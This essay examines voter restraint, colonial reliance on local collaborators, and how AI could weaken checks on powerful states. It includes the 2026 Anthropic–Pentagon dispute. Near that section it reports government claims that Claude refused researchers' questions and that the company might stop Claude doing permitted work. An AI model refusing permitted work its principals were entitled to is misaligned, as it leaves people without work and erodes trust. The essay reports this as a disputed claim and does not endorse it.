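Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked 1,273 Americans whether to bomb the nuclear sites of an imaginary country. Support was 11.4 percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. In a 2020 article they found that people were also more willing to attack a country that violated human rights, because they thought it more dangerous and felt a duty to intervene. *We only care what you do not who you are* replicated this result in two surveys and found that it hardly mattered whether the abusive country was an ally. This concern doesn't necessarily protect the victims of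 abuse, since it makes voters more willing to attack the country where those victims live.

In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. Respondents could continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Fifty-six percent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent preferred it when it would kill 2 million. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery later found that Americans were less willing to bomb civilians if the survey first prompted them to think about ethics and law. The original result may therefore overstate how firm these preferences are, but governments at war seldom encourage such reflection.

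Race may also influence who benefits from voters' restraint. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, repeated the 2013 experiment with 1,626 Americans and told some of them whether the country was mostly white. They also measured ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own culture is superior. When they gave no information about race, support for a strike was lower if the country was a democracy:

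| Respondents | Effect of democracy on support, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| All | −0.31 |
| More ethnocentric half | −0.52 |
| Less ethnocentric half | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

The more ethnocentric half of respondents stopped favouring democracies when the country was mostly non-white. In a second survey of 2,659 Americans, describing the country as non-white cut the effect of its being a democracy by about 45 percent. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that the word "democracy" makes many Americans think of white countries.

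The gap between the two halves in the first survey could easily be chance, since a gap that large would appear about one time in eight if ethnocentrism made no difference. But the *Supplementary Material* (2024) to Rathbun and colleagues' article also reanalyses the 2013 survey and an older one of 1,035 Britons, and in both the effect of democracy grew significantly with ethnocentrism.

Tomz and Weeks (2025) replied in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, using the same data. Respondents who knew the country's race were still 0.25 points less willing to strike a democracy than a non-democracy, and they were not significantly more willing to attack a non-white country than a white one. In another survey, only 16 percent thought a democracy was probably mostly white, compared with 6 percent for a non-democracy.

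The two teams also compared how often words for democracy and race appear in similar contexts in English texts. Tomz and Weeks reversed Rathbun and colleagues' result by using the American government's racial categories. But Kim (2026), in *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models*, used newer language models and reached the same conclusion as Rathbun and colleagues.

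Tomz and Weeks have the better argument about the average American, who seems less willing to attack a democracy whatever the race of its people. Their reply is less convincing about ethnocentric people, because several surveys find the pattern among them. Race can also matter in other ways. The preprint *More Equal than Others* reports that white Americans gave less support to an imaginary invaded country if its people looked Arab or Asian, but not if they looked Black.

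### What the successful campaigns had in common

| Campaign | Who could decide the outcome | Cost of giving way | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | Rulers worried about legitimacy in 1807, Dissenting voters after 1832 | High | 20 years to the ban, 60 more to end the Atlantic trade | Success |
| Church Committee | Large Democratic majorities in Congress | Low | About 2 years | New limits, partly evaded |
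| Anti-apartheid law | Republican senators facing elections | Low | 14 years from the first bill | Success |
| Anti-Imperialist League | Voters for whom other issues mattered more | Low | Over 20 years | Failure |
| Iraq protests in Britain | Conservatives, who supported the war | Moderate | Under a year | Failure |

People had to know about the abuse, but knowing was rarely enough. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discusses the many people who were horrified by the slave trade but did nothing about it. The Hola debate of 1959 also informed the public well, yet the government did not lose an election over it.

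Successful campaigners had an organization that could keep going after defeats, as the Congo Reform Association did for nine years. They also had allies whose support politicians needed. Kaufmann and Pape argue that a small moral movement has most influence when the government's hold on power is weak and more than one party can gain from helping the movement. The abolitionists could work with both parties, while the Anti-Imperialist League depended on William Jennings Bryan, whom many of its members would not support.

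Who bears the cost of a reform may matter more than how large the cost is. Britain went through with abolition despite the expense, while the United States kept the Philippines even though leaving would have been cheap. The losses from British abolition fell mostly on a small group of planters who had little power in Parliament. American slave owners dominated their states' politics, and it took a civil war to defeat them.

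These campaigns took time. The abolitionists needed two decades to win the first ban, and most colonial wars ended much sooner. Citizens are therefore more likely to stop a lasting abuse, such as a trade or an alliance, than a massacre or a short war. We also know about these campaigns mainly because they were large or successful, so a list of them probably makes citizens look more effective than they usually are.

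### Parallels in autocracies

Some autocrats ended abuses without a public campaign. Denmark's absolute monarchy decided in 1792 to ban its subjects from the slave trade, effective in 1803, four years before Britain's ban. The trade mattered little to Denmark's economy, and the government expected Britain and France to abolish their own trades and then press smaller countries to do the same. A decree was much faster than Britain's twenty years of petitions, but a ruler could reverse it just as quickly. Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, eight years after the revolutionary government abolished it.

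Autocracies whose own people made them treat outsiders better are much harder to find. When eight Soviet citizens protested in Red Square against the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the police arrested them within minutes, and most went to camps, exile or psychiatric hospitals. In 1980 the government exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to a closed city after he criticized the war in Afghanistan.

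The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan is the closest parallel. Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting to end the war, but he had also loosened censorship, and newspapers had begun to print accounts of the war by soldiers and families. The last troops left in February 1989. That December the newly elected Soviet legislature, the Congress of People's Deputies, condemned the decision to invade.

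## Empires' need for local collaborators, and what AI would remove

Empires depended on local rulers, soldiers, police, clerks and interpreters, who did most of the work of governing and sometimes refused to do it. Historians call these people collaborators, a term used here without moral judgement. AI could eventually do much of their work.

The British historian Ronald Robinson argued in a 1972 essay, *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, that European empires depended on local collaborators. In his account, colonizers had few men and little money, so they needed local leaders to supply taxes, labour and order, and offered them weapons, salaries, trade or status in return. Each leader also had to keep enough support among his own people to deliver what he had promised. If the Europeans demanded too much, he lost his followers and was no longer useful to the colonizers. Robinson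 argued that colonizers took direct control where such bargains broke down, and that empires ended when they ran out of collaborators. According to *Informal Empire*, a study of the term, collaboration also explained how Britain dominated countries it never annexed.

Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues note in *Cooperation and Empire* that most historians before Robinson had ignored collaborators. The book mostly uses the word "cooperation", because French and German readers associate "collaboration" with people who served Nazi occupiers.

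### Officials and subjects

A few European officials governed enormous populations.

| Territory | European officials | Population | People per official |
|---|---|---|---|
| British India, early 20th century | About 1,000 in the elite civil service | About 247 million | About 250,000 |
| Northern Nigeria, at the start of British rule | 9 | 10 million | About 1.1 million |
| Nigeria, late 1930s | Under 400 | 20 million | Over 50,000 |
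| Sudan under British rule | 140 | Over 9 million | Over 64,000 |
| British, French and Belgian colonies south of the Sahara, late 1930s | About 3,000 | Nearly 90 million | About 30,000 |

The last row comes from *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens, 2009). *The making and breaking of states* (Brown, 2013) gives figures from the 1921 census, which counted fewer than 157,000 Europeans in British India, or about one for every 1,600 people. Most of the European men were officials or soldiers.

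Historians disagree about how much British rule in India rested on force. *India*, a textbook on the last decades of the Raj, cites some 200,000 police and about fifty army battalions set aside to put down revolts, with armoured cars and aircraft. Brown thinks Britain had too few troops, and too unreliable a police force, to hold India without the consent of most Indians. Nearly all the police and most of the soldiers in those battalions were Indian, so even the threat of force depended on collaborators.

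### 1857 and the non-cooperation movement

Robinson's theory is hard to test, because after any empire falls a historian can say that its collaborators had withdrawn. The better tests are cases where collaborators withdrew first and we can see what followed.

In 1857 the East India Company, which ruled India for Britain, had more than 230,000 Indian soldiers and about 45,000 Europeans. That May, Indian soldiers of its Bengal army mutinied, and within months the British had lost most of that army and control of much of northern India. They regained control largely with the help of other Indians. The Madras and Bombay armies mostly stayed loyal, the British raised new regiments in Punjab, and Indian and Gurkha soldiers made up more than half of the force that retook Delhi. Most princes refused to join the rebels.

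After the mutiny, the British kept roughly one British soldier for every two Indian soldiers and recruited more heavily in Punjab and Nepal. They also promised the princes that they would annex no more states. Britain had lost control of a region for about a year, and its concessions went mainly to Indian rulers. The change in recruitment showed that an empire could replace one group of collaborators with another.

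Mohandas Gandhi held much the same view as Robinson by 1909, when he wrote of the English, "They are not in India because of their strength, but because we keep them." In 1920 he launched a campaign of non-cooperation. He asked Indians to give back British honours and boycott government schools, courts and elections, and planned to ask them later to refuse to pay taxes or serve in the army and police. Only a few dozen of more than 5,000 title-holders gave up their titles, and few officials resigned. *India* explains this mainly by fear of prison, fines and beatings, though government jobs also paid fairly well. Gandhi called off the campaign in 1922 after a crowd killed 22 policemen.

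British rule lasted another 25 years, but *Myths of Continuity and European Exceptionalism* traces the nationalists' 1930 demand for complete independence partly to non-cooperation campaigns. By the 1940s, the withdrawal of cooperation that Gandhi had wanted was well under way. Thousands of Indian sailors mutinied in February 1946. On 31 December the viceroy, Lord Wavell, wrote that the British were "running on the momentum of our previous prestige".

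Britain was also close to bankruptcy, and Brown thinks American pressure prompted its 1942 offer of postwar independence. We can't tell how much each cause mattered. *The Late Colonial State Revisited* notes that historians still have no agreed explanation for the end of colonial rule. The Indian evidence supports the claim that an empire cannot govern once enough collaborators leave at the same time, which is narrower than Robinson's claim.

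### How collaborators limited and worsened colonial rule

The need for collaborators made rulers more cautious. Brown writes that the British in India watched tax levels closely and avoided interfering in religion and family life, especially after an outcry in 1891 over raising the age of consent from 10 to 12. In much of Africa, Richens argues, officials who ruled through chiefs had to accept what people recognized as custom, which frustrated plans to let individuals buy and sell land. These limits mostly served men with influence, and girls in India gained nothing from British caution about the age of consent.

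Collaborators also did much of the killing. Gurkhas were among the soldiers who shot into a peaceful crowd at Amritsar in 1919, killing 379 people by the official count. MacDonald found that indirect rule, which relied most on local allies, made attacks on civilians more likely. Beach's *The politics of collaboration* describes the Shona rising of 1896, in what is now Zimbabwe, as a mixture of rebels, neutrals and collaborators, though it looked like a united revolt to Europeans.

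Bührer and colleagues add that colonial governments usually responded with violence when cooperation failed, and that many local leaders' declarations of consent were coerced. Indirect rule may have caused lasting damage too. Richens compared 33 African colonies and found that those with more European administrators per person have grown faster since independence. He thinks thinly staffed governments left Africans competing for land and power through their chiefs, and that this hurt the poorest most.

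An empire that replaced its collaborators with AI would inflame fewer local feuds. But the people it ruled would lose their best means of making foreign rule unworkable, which is refusing to collaborate.

### Six restraints

Collaborators were one of six things that repeatedly limited what powerful states did to outsiders.

| Restraint | Example | Effect of AI that replaces soldiers, police, interpreters and analysts |
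|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | Indian sailors and officials in the 1940s | Much weaker |
| The ruler's own casualties | France in Algeria | Much weaker |
| Expense | France's small police force in the Congo | Weaker, if the systems are cheap to run |
| Rival powers | British pressure on Leopold II | None directly, but a decisive lead would remove rivals |
| Leaks by insiders | Joseph Darby at Abu Ghraib | Weaker, because fewer people would know |
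| Voters' attention | British abolition | Unclear |

Armies already use AI for analysis. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an American army unit did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit used Maven, a system that combines sensor data and marks possible targets. The comparison comes from exercises, so the reduction in a real war could be smaller.

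No army has yet controlled a population with machines alone. Israel used AI heavily to choose targets in Gaza, but in 2025 it still called up about 60,000 reservists to take Gaza City and supported armed clans against Hamas. After American forces seized Venezuela's president in 2026, the United States still had to work through his vice-president. In Iran, no one willing to govern on American terms took power after the supreme leader's death. The Venezuelan and Iranian cases both fit Robinson's theory that empires depend on local collaborators.

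Casualties already restrain the United States less than they once did, as it lost very few troops in the Iran war. Merom thought soldiers' deaths turned citizens against small wars. If no soldiers die, opposition would have to come from objections to the brutality itself, and many people in Britain did not object to the brutality in Kenya.

AI could make control much cheaper. Suppose an analyst can read 200 intercepted messages a day. A government that wanted to read a billion a day would need five million analysts. If a model can read a message for a hundredth of a cent, the same work costs $100,000 a day, which almost any government could afford. Even if AI replaced soldiers, a war could still be expensive for voters in other ways, such as higher fuel prices.

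Secrets would also be easier to keep with fewer people involved. If each person who knows about an abuse has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 86 percent when 2,000 people know and 2 percent when 20 do.

On the other hand, AI systems keep records, and technology companies employ people who can leak them. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli news organizations, using leaked documents and insiders' accounts, reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft cut off some of the services in September. By then military intelligence had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere, but this is still a rare case of a company withdrawing its technology to protect foreigners.

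AI could make it easier for voters to read foreign newspapers and victims' accounts, and for governments to flood voters with propaganda. But a lack of information may not be the main problem, since publicity did not stop the American strikes on boats.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The companies that make AI could become a new kind of collaborator, because an army that uses their models needs their cooperation. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, barred the Pentagon from using them for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). When Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, demanded in February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

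The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in conducting mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Hegseth nevertheless declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

The surveillance limit did not protect foreigners abroad. In a statement quoted by DW, Amodei called mass *domestic* surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" but supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*, the Pentagon could still use Claude for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and operational planning. American law makes a similar distinction. A 2008 law let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the government reported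 about 292,000 foreign targets for 2024.

Foreigners living in the United States are a less clear case. "Domestic" surveillance would include them, but surveillance "of Americans" might not. The difference matters because the State Department planned, according to a March 2025 Axios report, to use AI to find foreign students whose social media appeared to support Hamas and cancel their visas.

The weapons limit would have protected foreigners, who are the most likely targets of American weapons. But Amodei defended it by arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control. He said that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. If they became reliable, Anthropic's stated reason for the limit would no longer apply.

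Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. The government disagreed, and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence that Anthropic had said one potential operation would break its terms and that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. These accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing what the operation was.

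In August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a similar Pentagon order under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop Claude from doing permitted work.

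Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, much as the British turned to Punjab for soldiers after 1857. OpenAI announced an agreement within about a day of the deadline, and later said it barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Employees of rival companies had signed open letters supporting Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). If all the leading companies had kept Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use weaker models. Even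 then, foreigners abroad would have gained only the limit on weapons.

### The case for expecting better conduct

Amodei made his main argument for democratic leadership in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI by securing its supply of chips and keeping them from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its aim of promoting democracy. He hopes autocracies would eventually find it better to join than to compete.

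Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be militarily decisive. He fears that a dictator with that lead could rule forever, because robot police and AI surveillance would never join a coup or rebellion. His argument resembles Robinson's theory, applied to a ruler's own country. Aschenbrenner trusts America's constitutional checks more than he trusts any dictator, and he wants the United States to share AI's peaceful benefits with other countries.

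Both arguments need only that a democracy would treat outsiders better than the likely alternative would.

Several motives for past cruelty might also weaken. Belgian officials forced people in the Congo to grow cotton and carry loads, and settlers in Queensland wanted grazing land. A country whose machines did most of its work would have less reason to force people to work or to take their land. If Downes is right that desperation leads democracies to kill civilians, a democracy that could win quickly should also have less reason to do so.

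Better sensors could help soldiers tell fighters from civilians, and a record of every order would make abuses easier to trace. A government with cheap AI administrators might also avoid the harm that Richens attributes to thinly staffed rule. AI systems could refuse unlawful orders more consistently than soldiers do, if their makers trained them to and governments allowed it.

### The case against

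A case for democratic dominance needs several premises, and the record casts doubt on most of them.

Several states might stay close in AI instead of one dominating, and weaker countries could then still play them off against one another. A country that races for a decisive lead may make this less likely. Aschenbrenner thinks the race is unavoidable, and if he is right, this objection to racing matters less.

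The premise that a democracy would treat outsiders better is best supported for countries whose friendship the democracy needs. Democracies were less likely than other colonial powers to fight their colonies over independence, and American allies in Western Europe did better than Soviet allies in Eastern Europe. But MacDonald found no sign that democracies spared civilians more in colonial wars, and the United States helped to overthrow several elected governments.

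A democracy that dominates in AI might not remain a democracy. Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictator whose machines never rebel applies equally to an elected leader who refuses to leave office. Amodei made a similar point in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, warning that AI tools need so few people to run them that they could bypass the safeguards that keep a democracy's army and spies from turning on its own citizens. If that happened, the foreign peoples it dominated would be living under an autocracy.

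A state that needed less from foreigners would not necessarily treat them better. It would have one less reason to exploit them, but they would lose much of their bargaining power. Settlers who wanted land without its inhabitants were among the most destructive colonizers. After 1945 the United States was most generous to countries whose factories and armies it wanted, and AI could make both less valuable to it. A dominant state would still want minerals, energy and sites for military bases. The terms the United States obtained for Venezuela's oil in 2026 show that a country with advanced AI can still want a weaker country's resources.

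Precise weapons might save civilians in any one strike, but leaders may order more strikes when each one seems cheaper and less deadly. If better targeting cut civilian deaths from 2 to 0.5 per strike, and the number of strikes rose fivefold, total civilian deaths would rise by 25 percent. Accuracy also doesn't correct bad information about a target. The American missile that destroyed a school in Minab in February 2026 hit the building its operators had chosen.

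Monitoring would protect foreigners from abuse only if someone outside the government could read the records and act on them. The government that committed the abuse would usually own those records. British officials burned colonial files, and the Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab.

Amodei offers to share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition, not with everyone. Empires also rewarded collaborators, but colonial rulers needed something in return and had to keep their side of the bargain. A democracy that dominated AI might not need anything that poor countries could withhold.

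### Three ways of forecasting

A forecaster can look for similar past cases, reason from causes or extend trends. These methods give different predictions because each assumes something different will stay the same.

Forecasts from past cases depend on which cases seem similar. Colonial wars suggest that a dominant democracy would often attack civilians who resisted it, as Britain and the United States did in 61 of the 92 cases on MacDonald's list. America's covert operations in the Cold War, most of which backed authoritarian forces, suggest that a dominant democracy would often install friendly dictators. America's treatment of Western Europe and Japan suggests aid, trade and eventual self-government. Which cases are most relevant depends mostly on whether foreigners in an age of advanced AI would be more like West Germans in 1950, whom Washington needed, or like Guatemalans in 1954.

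Reasoning from causes gives a more pessimistic forecast about control, because AI would weaken several of the restraints on powerful states and a decisive lead would remove the check from rival powers. The forecast is more hopeful about some kinds of violence, because a state with less need for land, labour or local militias would have fewer reasons for forced labour and settler massacres. A dominant democracy might then kill fewer foreigners while watching them more closely and overruling their governments more often. Both forecasts depend on identifying the right causes, and historians still disagree about why empires ended.

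The trend for democracies looks better if we measure deaths or conquest than if we count interventions. The United States killed far fewer people in Iraq than in Vietnam, and unlike the European empires, it did not annex the country it conquered. But on Kushi and Toft's figures, it intervened abroad at least 2.4 times as often per year after the Cold War as before it. Extending either trend assumes that its causes will continue. Guerrillas, casualties and expense all helped make conquest unattractive, and AI could weaken each of these deterrents.

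For the next few years, while armies still need soldiers and local allies, recent trends are probably the best guide to how a democracy dominant in AI would treat foreign peoples, and the interventions of 2025 and 2026 should count heavily in them. The larger its lead in AI, the more important it becomes to understand what caused past behavior, because the trends and past cases come from a world in which empires needed collaborators.
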